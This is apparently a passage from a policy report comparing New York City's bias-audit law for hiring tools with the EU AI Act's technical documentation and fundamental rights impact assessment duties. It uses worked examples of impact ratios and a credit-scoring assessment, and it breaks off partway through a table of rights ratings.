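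Despite these limits, some companies presented their audits as proof of fairness. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

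### Who counts as an independent auditor

The law requires an auditor with no financial interest in the employer or the tool, but does not require a licence or any particular training. Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners in the second half of 2023, most of whom worked for firms offering audit-related services. They found four kinds of service, which some firms combined: preparing a company for its audit, carrying out the audit, advising on how to fix problems, and certifying that someone else had done the audit properly.

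Combining auditing with advice can compromise an auditor's independence, because a firm that hopes to sell advice has a reason not to upset its client. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bans financial auditors from doing certain other work for the companies they audit. Local Law 144 has no equivalent list of prohibited work. Some interviewees thought that auditors should never advise the client, while others said they could do a better audit after helping the client organise its data. According to the interviews, some early audits were done by another department of the same employer, which claimed that this was independent enough. That is a poor reading of the law, which requires an auditor with no stake in the outcome.

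Even careful auditors depend on employers and vendors for data. The employer is legally responsible for the audit, but the vendor often holds the records and may refuse to share them because of trade secrets or confidentiality agreements. One auditor had to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get the data. Another interviewee had clients who concluded that, because they did not collect data on sex or ethnicity, their tools could not be biased.

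The rules forbid auditors from guessing applicants' sex or race, but interviewees said guessing happened anyway, often based on people's names. One client with no data on sex assumed that half of its applicants were women because women are about half of the American population. Calculations based on that assumption could not show whether the tool treated women fairly.

The rules also gave auditors little guidance on which records to include. One auditor said that someone acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". No interviewee admitted to doing this, and the study does not show how common it is. Without the original records, readers of an audit can't tell whether it was done.

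Most interviewees liked the idea of the law even though they thought it was badly designed. One described it as a poor first attempt that would make later ones better. Some said the audits had led clients to write down how their AI systems worked and to discuss them more widely. An audit can therefore help inside a company even when the published numbers are poor, though these accounts come from people who sell audits.

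### Why a missing audit does not prove a breach

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits and notices as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Among 391 employers, the study found 18 with audit reports and 13 with notices to candidates. Only 14 of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City had a report. The sample came largely from organisations that hire Cornell University students, so it may not represent restaurants or warehouses.

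These low numbers could have several explanations besides widespread disobedience. Wright and colleagues use "null compliance" to describe a situation in which outsiders can't tell whether an employer has broken the law or has no duty under it. They list seven reasons why someone might not find the documents. The second column of this table applies the law's requirements to each.

| Possible reason | Is it a breach? |
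|---|---|
| The employer does not use such a tool. | No. |
| It uses a tool but has never heard of the law. | Yes, if the law covers the tool. |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool. | Only if it is mistaken. |
| It is still looking for an auditor. | Yes, if it is already using a covered tool. |
| It has an audit but keeps it private to avoid legal trouble. | Yes, if it uses a covered tool. |
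| It sends the notice by email or post. | No, but it must still publish the audit summary. |
| It has put the documents somewhere hard to find. | Probably, since the audit summary must be conspicuous. |

The researchers also asked employers directly, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools, but not for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers had stopped using the tools altogether, even though the city was not enforcing the law. Outsiders cannot distinguish an employer that has stopped using a biased tool, as the law's supporters would want, from one that is hiding a bad audit.

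Some employers seem to hide their audit results. Several auditors told the researchers that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, which is hard to reconcile with nine low ratios out of 386. The most likely explanation is that employers with good results are more willing to publish.

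Employers also have an incentive not to publish their audits. A low impact ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit can cost much more than the fine for not publishing. A lawyer might reasonably advise a client that publishing is the greater risk. The law would work better if employers had to send every audit to the city, and if those that considered their tools exempt had to register them and explain why. The city could then check the explanations and would know how many audits to expect.

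### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit that found the DCWP's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective". The DCWP relied mainly on complaints, but few people complained and some who tried could not get through. DLA Piper reports that when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information line, 75% of the calls went to the wrong place. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law. Their firm, DCI Consulting, carries out bias audits, so it benefits when employers expect stricter enforcement.

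The DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations involving audit quality, auditors' independence, data and methods, and publication. These are not court findings, and one company may have had several, but a few borderline cases cannot explain a difference this large. The DCWP did not use its formal workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, though it could have done both.

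The choice of companies was at least as important a weakness. Researchers at Cornell and the ACLU had compiled lists of employers with published audits, and the DCWP took the 32 names from those lists. It therefore checked employers that had made some effort to comply, and could not find any that had published nothing.

It is unclear how far the DCWP thought its powers went. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller found that the law allowed proactive enforcement but that the DCWP rarely used it. The Comptroller's reading seems more persuasive, since the DCWP had reviewed 32 companies without waiting for a complaint about each.

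In its response, the DCWP said it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources explained its reliance on complaints. The first point is weak, because an agency that receives few complaints and misses most of the problems in its own reviews would have little evidence. The DCWP accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training and tracking, regular checks that employers renew their audits, and more use of interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller had found, although it said it might look into some.

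### New leadership and federal changes in 2026

The DCWP has become more assertive since then. Its commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. A November briefing from the law firm WilmerHale, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), reports that the department has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and an interest in algorithmic decisions. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. An October article in The Chief, *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026), describes Levine's AI strategy as mainly enforcing existing laws and strengthening the city's ability to challenge technology companies.

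The department has many other priorities, including hidden fees, personalised prices and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. As far as published accounts show, it had not fined anyone under Local Law 144 by mid-November 2026. The proposed rules that WilmerHale lists are about fees and AI chatbots, so they would not change the audits.

New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), the only new city law on hiring tools, orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect city employees, including in hiring. It does not change the audit requirement.

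Changes in federal policy may matter more. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department issued a legal opinion that the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, are unlawful and unconstitutional because they encourage employers to take race into account. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed references to them from its hiring regulations. The EEOC plans to rescind its part of the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The National Law Review reported that the agency expected to take final action in November 2026, with effect from January 2027.

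Former agency leaders reject the Justice Department's reasoning, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. They argue that Supreme Court decisions over many years support the rule that an employer can be liable for a practice with unequal effects even if it did not intend to discriminate. That rule is also part of a federal statute, which an agency can't repeal by withdrawing guidelines.

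New York's auditors can keep calculating impact ratios because the city's rules define them without a federal threshold. But the audits use racial and ethnic categories from a workforce report that employers file with the EEOC, and the EEOC is trying to abolish that report, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026). The city may therefore have to write its own list of categories.

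Publishing audits was supposed to put pressure on employers partly because a low ratio could attract a federal investigation, which the federal retreat has made less likely. Employers may therefore have less to fear from publishing an honest audit. They still risk private lawsuits, though, so this probably won't persuade many employers with bad results to publish them unless the city also starts to fine those that don't.

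### The five questions for New York's audits

| Question | Bias audits under Local Law 144 |
|---|---|
| Who must act? | An employer or employment agency that uses a covered tool. In practice it decides for itself whether the law covers the tool. |
| What must they record? | Selection rates (or the share of high scores) and impact ratios by sex, race and combinations of the two, and the number of applicants whose information is missing. The employer publishes a summary. |
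| Who decides on the strength of the record? | Nobody has to. The employer can keep using the tool whatever the ratios are. |
| Who checks the record? | The independent auditor calculates the ratios. The DCWP can review what employers publish, but has mostly waited for complaints. |
| What follows if it is missing or wrong? | A possible fine of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. A low ratio carries no penalty under this law, but can be evidence in a discrimination case. |

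## The EU AI Act's technical file for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act puts its main duties on the companies that make hiring software, whereas New York's law regulates the employers and employment agencies that use it. The Act applies to any provider that sells in the EU, wherever it is based, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must test it, write a technical file showing how it meets the Act's requirements, and sign a declaration that it does.

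These duties were due to apply to hiring tools from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that came into force six days before that date, postponed them to 2 December 2027. No authority has therefore enforced the requirements described below yet.

An imaginary company with 120 employees sells a tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants. It trained the tool on past applications and recruiters' decisions. A supermarket chain wants to use the tool to choose whom to interview.

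### Why the tool is high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. A provider can argue that a system on the list poses no significant risk, for example because it only converts CVs to a standard format. The provider must write down that argument before the sale and register the system.

The ranking tool doesn't qualify for this exception, because the Act denies it to systems that profile people, and scoring someone's suitability for a job is profiling. This is stricter than New York's rule, which lets an employer avoid the audit by giving the interview slightly more weight than the score.

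### Looking for risks and bias

Article 9 requires a risk management process that runs for as long as the provider supports the system. The provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. A CV-ranking tool, for example, might rank people with career breaks lower, which would put many mothers at a disadvantage. Recruiters might misuse it by reading only the first 20 CVs when the provider meant them to read 100. For each risk, the provider changes the design, adds a safeguard or warns the employer, and then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

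The provider must also test the tool before sale, against metrics and thresholds set beforehand. Unlike the streaming company's teams, it can't postpone the test or leave a threshold blank, but it chooses the thresholds itself.

Article 10 requires the provider to examine its training and test data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people employers will use the tool to assess. If the CVs came mostly from warehouses, for instance, the provider must consider whether they are suitable for a tool that will assess applicants for shop work.

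Neither article names a fairness measure. Suppose the provider tests the tool on 2,000 past applications, with these results:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applicants whom recruiters had judged suitable | 400 | 300 |
| Applicants whom the tool shortlists | 320 | 240 |
| Suitable applicants on the shortlist | 280 | 210 |
| Share of all applicants shortlisted | 32% | 24% |
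| Share of suitable applicants shortlisted | 70% | 70% |

The tool is fair by the equal opportunity measure, because suitable men and suitable women have the same 70% chance. But its impact ratio is 0.24 ÷ 0.32 = 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule. The provider could choose equal opportunity, set a limit of five percentage points and pass its own test. That might be the right choice, but the result depends on recruiters' past judgements. If recruiters had overlooked 100 suitable women, the equal 70% figures would not show this. Staff judgements may have distorted Amsterdam's test in a similar way.

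EU equality law also applies to hiring, and it sets no numerical threshold either. The AI Act adds a written record of the provider's choice, which an inspector can dispute.

### What goes into the file

Article 11 requires the provider to finish the technical documentation before selling the system and then keep it up to date. Annex IV sets out nine parts, which include a general description of the system, a detailed account of how the provider built and tested it, its limits, the risk management process, later changes, the standards applied, and a plan for monitoring the system after sale.

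Several entries concern fairness:

- the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, including assumptions about the groups on whom customers will use the system
- where the training data came from, and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned it
- the metrics used to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts", and the test reports, which the people responsible must date and sign
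- the system's accuracy for specific groups, alongside its overall accuracy
- foreseeable sources of discrimination
- an explanation of why the performance metrics suit this system

Much of this comes from the voluntary proposals of 2018. The Act calls for "datasheets" on training data, and its requirement to report accuracy by group gives legal force to the disaggregated evaluation that most model cards omit. The signed test reports let an inspector see who vouched for what and when, as the second employee's signature does on an invoice.

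But Annex IV doesn't list the groups. A provider could report accuracy for shop staff and warehouse staff and claim to have covered the relevant ones. Sex, age and ethnicity are the obvious groups for a hiring tool because discrimination law protects them, and an authority would have good grounds to reject a file without them. The annex also doesn't mention combinations, such as older women. New York's auditors cover some combinations by crossing sex with race.

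If the company built the tool on someone else's general-purpose model, it is still responsible for the finished product. It needs a written agreement with its supplier on the information and technical access required to comply. That agreement matters for fairness because the documentation form in the EU's code of practice has no place for bias test results.

### Logs, human oversight and quality management

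Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically. For the ranking tool, useful log entries would include which version ranked an application and whether a recruiter changed the order. The provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Six months may be too short for a discrimination claim, because applicants often don't know how others fared until much later.

Under Article 14, on human oversight, the provider must design the tool so that a recruiter can understand its limits, avoid trusting it too readily, overrule a ranking and stop using it. A recruiter who saw only the top 20 names would find it difficult to overrule the ranking, so it would help to also show why a CV ranked 200th. The provider's instructions for use, which go to the employer, describe these oversight measures, the tool's accuracy and known risks and, "when appropriate", its performance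 for specific groups. Some employers will use the instructions for the separate fundamental rights assessment that the Act requires of certain deployers.

Article 17 requires a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for all of this work, including test schedules, data handling, incident reports and record-keeping. They must also state which managers and staff are responsible for each task. The company could use them to create a genuine control, for example by letting its head of testing hold back a new version. But it could also give the final decision to its head of sales, because the article does not require the person who approves a release to be independent.

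### The provider marks its own work

Before sale, the system must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. For hiring tools, the provider carries out this check itself. It verifies its quality management system, examines its own technical file and confirms that it developed the tool as the file describes. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and enters the tool in a public EU database. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

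New York requires an independent auditor for a much simpler calculation. The practical argument for self-assessment is that too few outside bodies are able to check AI systems. Companies and civil society groups interviewed for *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) raised the limited capacity of the bodies that certify regulated products. Self-assessment is also cheaper, and a false declaration exposes the company to fines, although the threat of fines works only if somebody eventually inspects the file.

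The table shows who is likely to read each record and what the national authority that supervises the market can demand.

| Step | What the provider writes | Who reads it | What an authority can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Risks, measures, thresholds, reasons for accepting what remains | The provider's managers | The records, in a language it easily understands |
| Data | Origin, gaps, bias checks | The provider's developers and testers | Access to the training and test data themselves |
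| Technical documentation | The Annex IV file | The provider, during its self-assessment | The whole file, for ten years after the tool goes on the market |
| Logging | Automatic records | The provider and the employer | Logs under the provider's control |
| Human oversight | Design measures and instructions for use | The employer and its recruiters | Evidence that the measures work |
| Quality management | Policies, procedures, responsibilities | Staff and internal auditors | The documentation of the system |
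| Conformity assessment | A signed declaration | Employers and authorities | A copy, and corrections if the claim is false |
| Registration | A public summary, the declaration and the instructions | Anyone | A complete and accurate entry |
| Monitoring after sale | A plan, performance data, incident reports | The provider | Repair, withdrawal or recall of the tool |

An authority can obtain the source code if documents and tests don't settle whether the tool complies. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also access documentation and ask for a technical test if the documents are not enough. If a company builds a hiring tool on its own general-purpose model, the EU's AI Office, rather than the national authority, generally supervises the tool.

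These powers go far beyond what New York's enforcers use. An inspector with the data could recalculate the table of 2,000 applications and work out the impact ratio the provider left out. Job applicants can read the database entry and the instructions, including any group results there, but not the test reports.

### Monitoring after sale

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the tool performs in use. The provider must also report serious incidents, which include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, normally within 15 days of learning of them. A tool that illegally discriminates could therefore cause a reportable incident even if it works as designed.

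Discrimination is harder to notice than a broken machine. A recruiter who sees one ranked list can't tell whether women rank lower across 300 shops. To find out, the provider would need results from its customers, broken down by group. The Act requires a monitoring plan but doesn't specify how large a gap between groups should trigger an investigation. A sensible plan would set that threshold and state what data each employer sends and how often.

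A provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is whichever is lower. A smaller company with a turnover of €20 million could therefore be fined up to €600,000, while a large one with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million.

### Standards and the presumption of conformity

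Engineers need more detail before they can apply phrases such as "sufficiently representative" and "acceptable". EU product law normally leaves that detail to harmonised standards, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes as translating legal requirements into technical specifications. The Commission requests a standard, and CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, write it through a joint committee. The committee sends a draft to national standards bodies for comment, a stage called the enquiry. If the Commission accepts the finished standard, it lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

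From then on, the law presumes that a provider following the standard meets the requirements it covers. An authority that disagrees has to show why the system falls short. Following a standard is voluntary, but a provider that prefers its own method must describe it in the file and doesn't get the presumption. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't create the presumption either.

The standards are late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), as updated in October 2026, the Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. The organisations missed both that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. By October 2026 only one standard could support the presumption.

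That standard is EN 18286, on quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, it was adopted on 12 July 2026 and began to apply as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission listed it. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything". It gives companies a clear route to meeting Article 17, but a provider could have excellent procedures for approving tests and still choose a poor test of fairness.

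The standard on risk management matters more for that choice and is still a draft. The committee sent it out for enquiry in May 2026, according to the cover of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). Standards on data quality and human oversight are also in development. According to the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité, 35 of the joint committee's standards are under development and 18 are published. The published ones include competence requirements for professional AI ethicists, so a published standard doesn't necessarily help a provider meet the Act.

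To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that a delayed standard with a positive enquiry could skip the final vote. The committee would address comments from the enquiry in the next version (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The two bodies called the measure exceptional and temporary. It is understandable after two missed deadlines, but an objection that a bias test is too weak might have no effect until companies have already started to rely on the standard.

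A committee that writes "compare selection rates" or "compare error rates" into a standard is making a political choice as well as a technical one, because it is deciding what fairness means for thousands of products. In November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called for more openness about how these standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

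### The new dates

The Digital Omnibus, officially European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), changed the timetable as follows:

| Systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring, education and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

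The Commission originally proposed to start the duties six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, both preferred fixed dates (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Fixed dates let companies plan, but the duties on hiring tools will begin in December 2027 even if the standards on risk and data are not ready.

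The rules are much more lenient for systems already on the market. A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the deadline can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

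The imaginary company could therefore sell its tool to one supermarket in November 2027 and to fifty more in 2028, all without a technical file. This rule makes sense for a machine that a factory installed years ago, but software is easier to change and companies normally update it often. The rule also gives the provider a reason to leave a flawed model alone, because if correcting a bias against women required a significant redesign, the provider would have to do all the paperwork it had avoided. Buyers can still require the documents by contract, and a large supermarket chain has the bargaining power to do so.

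### Lighter documents for smaller firms

Small and medium-sized companies could already give the Annex IV information in a simplified form. The Omnibus extends this option to "small mid-caps", companies too large to count as small or medium-sized but with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. Small mid-caps also get the lower cap on fines and quality management requirements proportionate to their size. All small and medium-sized providers can now set up a quality management system in a simplified way, an option previously limited to companies with fewer than ten staff.

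The imaginary company, with 120 people, qualifies for all of this relief. Simpler procedures are reasonable for a company that size, which doesn't need a bank's layers of approval. Cutting the evidence on bias would be harder to defend, because a small firm's tool can rank a million CVs a year and the harm to an applicant doesn't depend on the vendor's size. How much the simplified form will leave out therefore matters more than who may use it.

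### Sensitive data for bias tests

A provider needs to know some people's ethnicity to compare results by ethnicity. EU data protection law restricts the use of this and other "special categories" of data, including health, religion and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, so the provider can compare results by sex or age under the ordinary rules on personal data.

The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use special categories of personal data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions. The Omnibus moves this permission to a new Article 4a and extends it to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The legislators reasoned that bias can also arise from how a customer uses a system, and gave the example of tools that assess applications for permits and licences.

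The conditions remain demanding. The company must first consider whether synthetic or anonymised data would be enough. It must also limit access and reuse, protect the data with strong security and delete the data after correcting the bias. Lewis Silkin (2026) reports that the Commission had proposed allowing processing where "necessary", but the Parliament and the Council restored "strictly necessary".

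Suppose 3,000 past applicants agree to state their ethnicity for a test. The provider could replace their names with codes, let two analysts compare the rankings, publish the totals and delete the answers after correcting the model. It can do this now because the permission already applies; legislators wanted providers to be able to prepare. Providers therefore have one less excuse for not testing, and they can avoid guessing ethnicity from names, a problem some of New York's auditors encountered.

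However, Article 4a doesn't require anyone to test for bias. High-risk providers will have to look for it under Article 10, but only from December 2027, and the Act places no matching duty on the other companies that gained the permission. The permission also doesn't help where nobody has collected the data. If few minority applicants volunteer their information, the results may be as uncertain as those of the New York audits with many unknowns.

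### Was the delay justified?

The legislators said they had delayed the requirements mainly because the standards, the national authorities and the arrangements for assessing conformity were late. Companies would have had to interpret the requirements on their own, at a higher cost than expected, and perhaps redo the work once the standards appeared.

Hacker and colleagues offer some support for this. In September and October 2025 they conducted 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups. Both groups broadly supported the Act's aims, but companies complained of repetitive documentation, unclear risk categories and a lack of guidance. Possible reactions that emerged included avoiding high-risk products and deliberately not complying. The German AI Association supported the study and opened its network to the researchers, so companies' concerns may be especially well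 represented. Fifteen interviews are also too few to show how common a problem is.

Civil society groups in the study warned that simplification must not weaken people's rights. They have more reason for concern now than when they gave the interviews, because any hiring tool sold during the 16-month delay can also use the exemption for existing systems. Applicants can still sue under equality and data protection law, but there may be no signed test report for their lawyers to request.

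The lack of standards also only partly explains the delay. Annex IV expressly allows a provider to describe its own solution, so the provider could have compared men's and women's results in August 2026 without a standard, though it lacked confidence that an authority would accept the method. A better compromise would have postponed fines and the full file but required providers to record basic results by group from the original date. Lewis Silkin points out that the underlying obligations haven't changed and take considerable time to meet, which is a reason for companies to start now.

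### Attempts to write the file

Researchers have no official files to study, so they have tried to write their own. Sovrano, Hine and colleagues (2025), in *Simplifying software compliance*, turned the Act's documentation requirements into a questionnaire. They then drafted technical documentation for two open-source systems, one that assesses credit and one that predicts medical expenses, and asked three independent legal experts to judge how well it met the requirements.

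They compared the experts' judgements with those of two automated methods. In the first, ChatGPT read the documentation in large chunks and scored each answer from 1 (not answered) to 5 (perfectly answered). Each answer's final score was its highest from any chunk, so one good passage could outweigh a contradiction elsewhere. The second method, a tool called DoXpert, retrieved the passages relevant to each question and used ChatGPT only to paraphrase them.

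DoXpert's scores had a moderate, statistically significant correlation with the experts' judgements. ChatGPT alone did poorly, especially on longer documents, and sometimes invented information. The researchers used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old, so the result is weak evidence of how well current models would do. A more lasting limit is that software can detect a missing bias test but can't determine from the text whether the company carried out a test the file describes. Two systems are also too few to represent the range of products in Annex III.

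*TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) instead provides templates for people to fill in. Data, models and finished applications have separate templates, so each team documents its own part and refers to the others. Keeping every version as an unchangeable record lets an auditor reconstruct what the company knew at the time.

The section on bias was particularly hard to draft because fairness measures conflict. The template doesn't prescribe a measure. It has space for the detection methods, results and corrections, and ends with a "Fairness Impact Statement" explaining the trade-offs. The provider of the ranking tool could use that statement to explain why it accepted an impact ratio of 0.75.

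One worked example of good documentation covers a model that finds people's outlines in photographs, as part of a system that recommends clothing sizes. The model worked well across genders and skin tones but slightly less well for some body shapes. Even for those, its average error was smaller than that of a trained person with a tape measure. The documentation still advises developers to test the whole system, because small errors can grow as they pass from one component to the next.

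Fifteen people, most of them in industry, gave feedback on the templates. Eight worried about repeating information, and seven thought the templates could be overwhelming. Developers would mostly record what software could capture automatically while they worked. Software can capture version numbers and test scores this way, but a person still has to write down the reasons for choosing a fairness measure.

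Neither study could test whether an authority would accept the documents, because no authority has yet judged one under these duties. It is also unknown how large a gap between groups inspectors will tolerate, how many files they will request, and whether companies will report bad results candidly. The most important unknown is whether writing the file will make hiring tools fairer. To find out, researchers will need test results from before and after December 2027, and a comparison with older tools that the duties don't cover.

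### The five questions for the technical file

| Question | A high-risk hiring tool under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|
| Who must act? | The provider, from 2 December 2027. For tools already on the market, usually only after a significant design change. |
| What must they record? | The Annex IV file, including bias checks, accuracy for specific groups and signed test reports. The provider chooses the fairness measure and the threshold. |
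| Who decides on the strength of the record? | The provider, which judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable and declares that the tool complies. |
| Who checks the record? | The provider itself before sale. Afterwards, a national authority can demand the file and the data, but doesn't have to inspect every tool. |
| What follows if it is missing or wrong? | Correction, withdrawal or recall, and a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. |

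## The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system may affect people's fundamental rights before they start using it. These are the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as non-discrimination, data protection and access to a court. The fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) describes how a particular organisation will use the system and whom that use will affect, while the provider's technical file describes the product itself.

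The duty was postponed along with the provider's duties and now starts on 2 December 2027. On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft of the questionnaire that deployers will have to fill in. Anyone can comment on it until 15 January 2027.

### Who has to carry one out

The wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* binds these deployers:

| Deployer | Systems it must assess |
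|---|---|
| Public bodies, such as a city's welfare department | All high-risk uses in Annex III except critical infrastructure |
| Private organisations that provide public services, such as a private school | The same |
| Any other organisation, such as a bank or an insurer | Only systems that score individuals' creditworthiness, or that assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance |

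The supermarket chain does not have to carry out an assessment for its CV-ranking tool because it is a private employer, but a public hospital that buys the same tool does. A rejected applicant loses just as much in either case, so this distinction is hard to defend as a measure of risk, although it spares many ordinary companies the paperwork. The Spanish consumer organisation CECU criticised the limited scope in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025).

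Article 27's scope is also vague because the article doesn't define "public services" and the Act's preamble gives only examples: education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice.

Many banks will not need to do an assessment in December 2027, because the exemption for high-risk systems already on the market covers deployers as well as providers. A bank can normally keep using its old scoring system without an assessment until someone significantly changes the system's design.

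### The draft template, part by part

The AI Office wrote the draft template with help from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the template's questions follow the structure of Article 27(1), which lists six things an assessment must contain.

Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring system for consumer loans. The bank receives 20,000 applications a year, and a loan officer sees the score before deciding on each one. For each of the assessment's six parts, the table shows how the bank might answer and what information it would want from the provider.

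| Part | The bank's answer | What it needs from the provider |
|---|---|---|
| The process in which it will use the system | Loan officers consult the score before they approve or refuse a consumer loan | The intended purpose, to check that consumer loans fall within it |
| How long and how often | For every application, for the next three years | How often the model will change |
| The people and groups likely to be affected | All applicants, and especially young adults and recent migrants, who have short credit histories | Which groups the training data covered |
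| Specific risks of harm to them | The system may give migrants low scores because it has no record of loans they repaid abroad | Known risks, and accuracy for specific groups |
| Human oversight | Officers can overrule a score and must record why | The oversight measures in the instructions for use |
| What happens if a risk materialises | A named manager can suspend the system, and a separate team handles complaints | A way to report the fault and get it corrected |

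Only the bank can answer the question about who applies for its loans. When it assesses the risks, it must take the provider's instructions for use into account. An explanatory notice published with the draft covers how the deployer's duty relates to the provider's.

*Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights* (Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues) points out that the assessment depends on cooperation between provider and deployer that Article 27 doesn't expressly require. The instructions for use don't always have to include results for specific groups, so the bank could find that it has no figures for migrants when it assesses the risks. It would do well to ask for them before signing the contract, while the provider still wants the sale.

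A bank that builds its own system is both provider and deployer, so it has to manage the risks of the design and assess the risks of its use. Much of the evidence for the two tasks will be the same.

### Reuse, updates and publication

The duty applies to the first use of a system. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, a deployer may, in similar cases, rely on an earlier FRIA or on the provider's impact assessment. Fifty small savings banks with the same system and much the same customers could sensibly share most of the work. But the Act doesn't define "similar", and a provider can't describe customers it has never seen in its assessment.

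The deployer must update the information when it considers that something has changed. For example, if the bank starts to use the scores for student loans, they will affect a new group of people. There is no fixed schedule for updates, so a bank that doesn't look for changes may never make one.

Once the bank has finished the assessment, it must notify the national market surveillance authority and submit the completed template. For banks, this authority is normally the financial supervisor. Authorities can waive the notification for systems they have urgently authorised for exceptional reasons, such as public security.

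The bank doesn't have to publish anything. Public authorities must register their use of a high-risk system in the EU database and include a summary of the assessment's findings, but the public can't see entries on policing, migration and border control. Canadian departments, by contrast, must publish their answers.

The final template will be compulsory and will also be available as an online tool. The AI Office has invited deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems, with a deadline of 4 December 2026 to volunteer. A good trial would have two teams assess the same system separately, because the AI Office would learn more from any large differences in the risks they found than from feedback that the form was easy to complete.

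### Rating each right

Article 27 requires the bank to identify risks but gives it no method for deciding how serious they are. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) sets out one for researchers who apply for EU funding. Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor at the Politecnico di Torino, wrote the note for the Commission's research department. It "does not constitute official EU guidance", and no bank has to follow it, but he designed the method to fit the AI Act.

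*Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the Commission's method works. For each right separately, the assessor judges likelihood from the probability of harm and the number of people exposed, and severity from the gravity of the harm and the effort needed to repair it. The assessor then gives each right a rating of low, medium, high or very high, without converting the ratings to numbers or averaging them across rights.

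Suppose the bank runs the system on last year's applications. Of the 20,000 applicants, 2,000 were recent migrants. The system would have refused half of them, compared with a quarter of everyone else. At that lower rate, it would have refused 500 migrants instead of 1,000. Some of the extra 500 refusals may be justified, but when the bank looks at a sample, it finds many people with steady incomes and no debts.

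It then rates four rights:

| Right | Likelihood | Severity | Risk | Risk after changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
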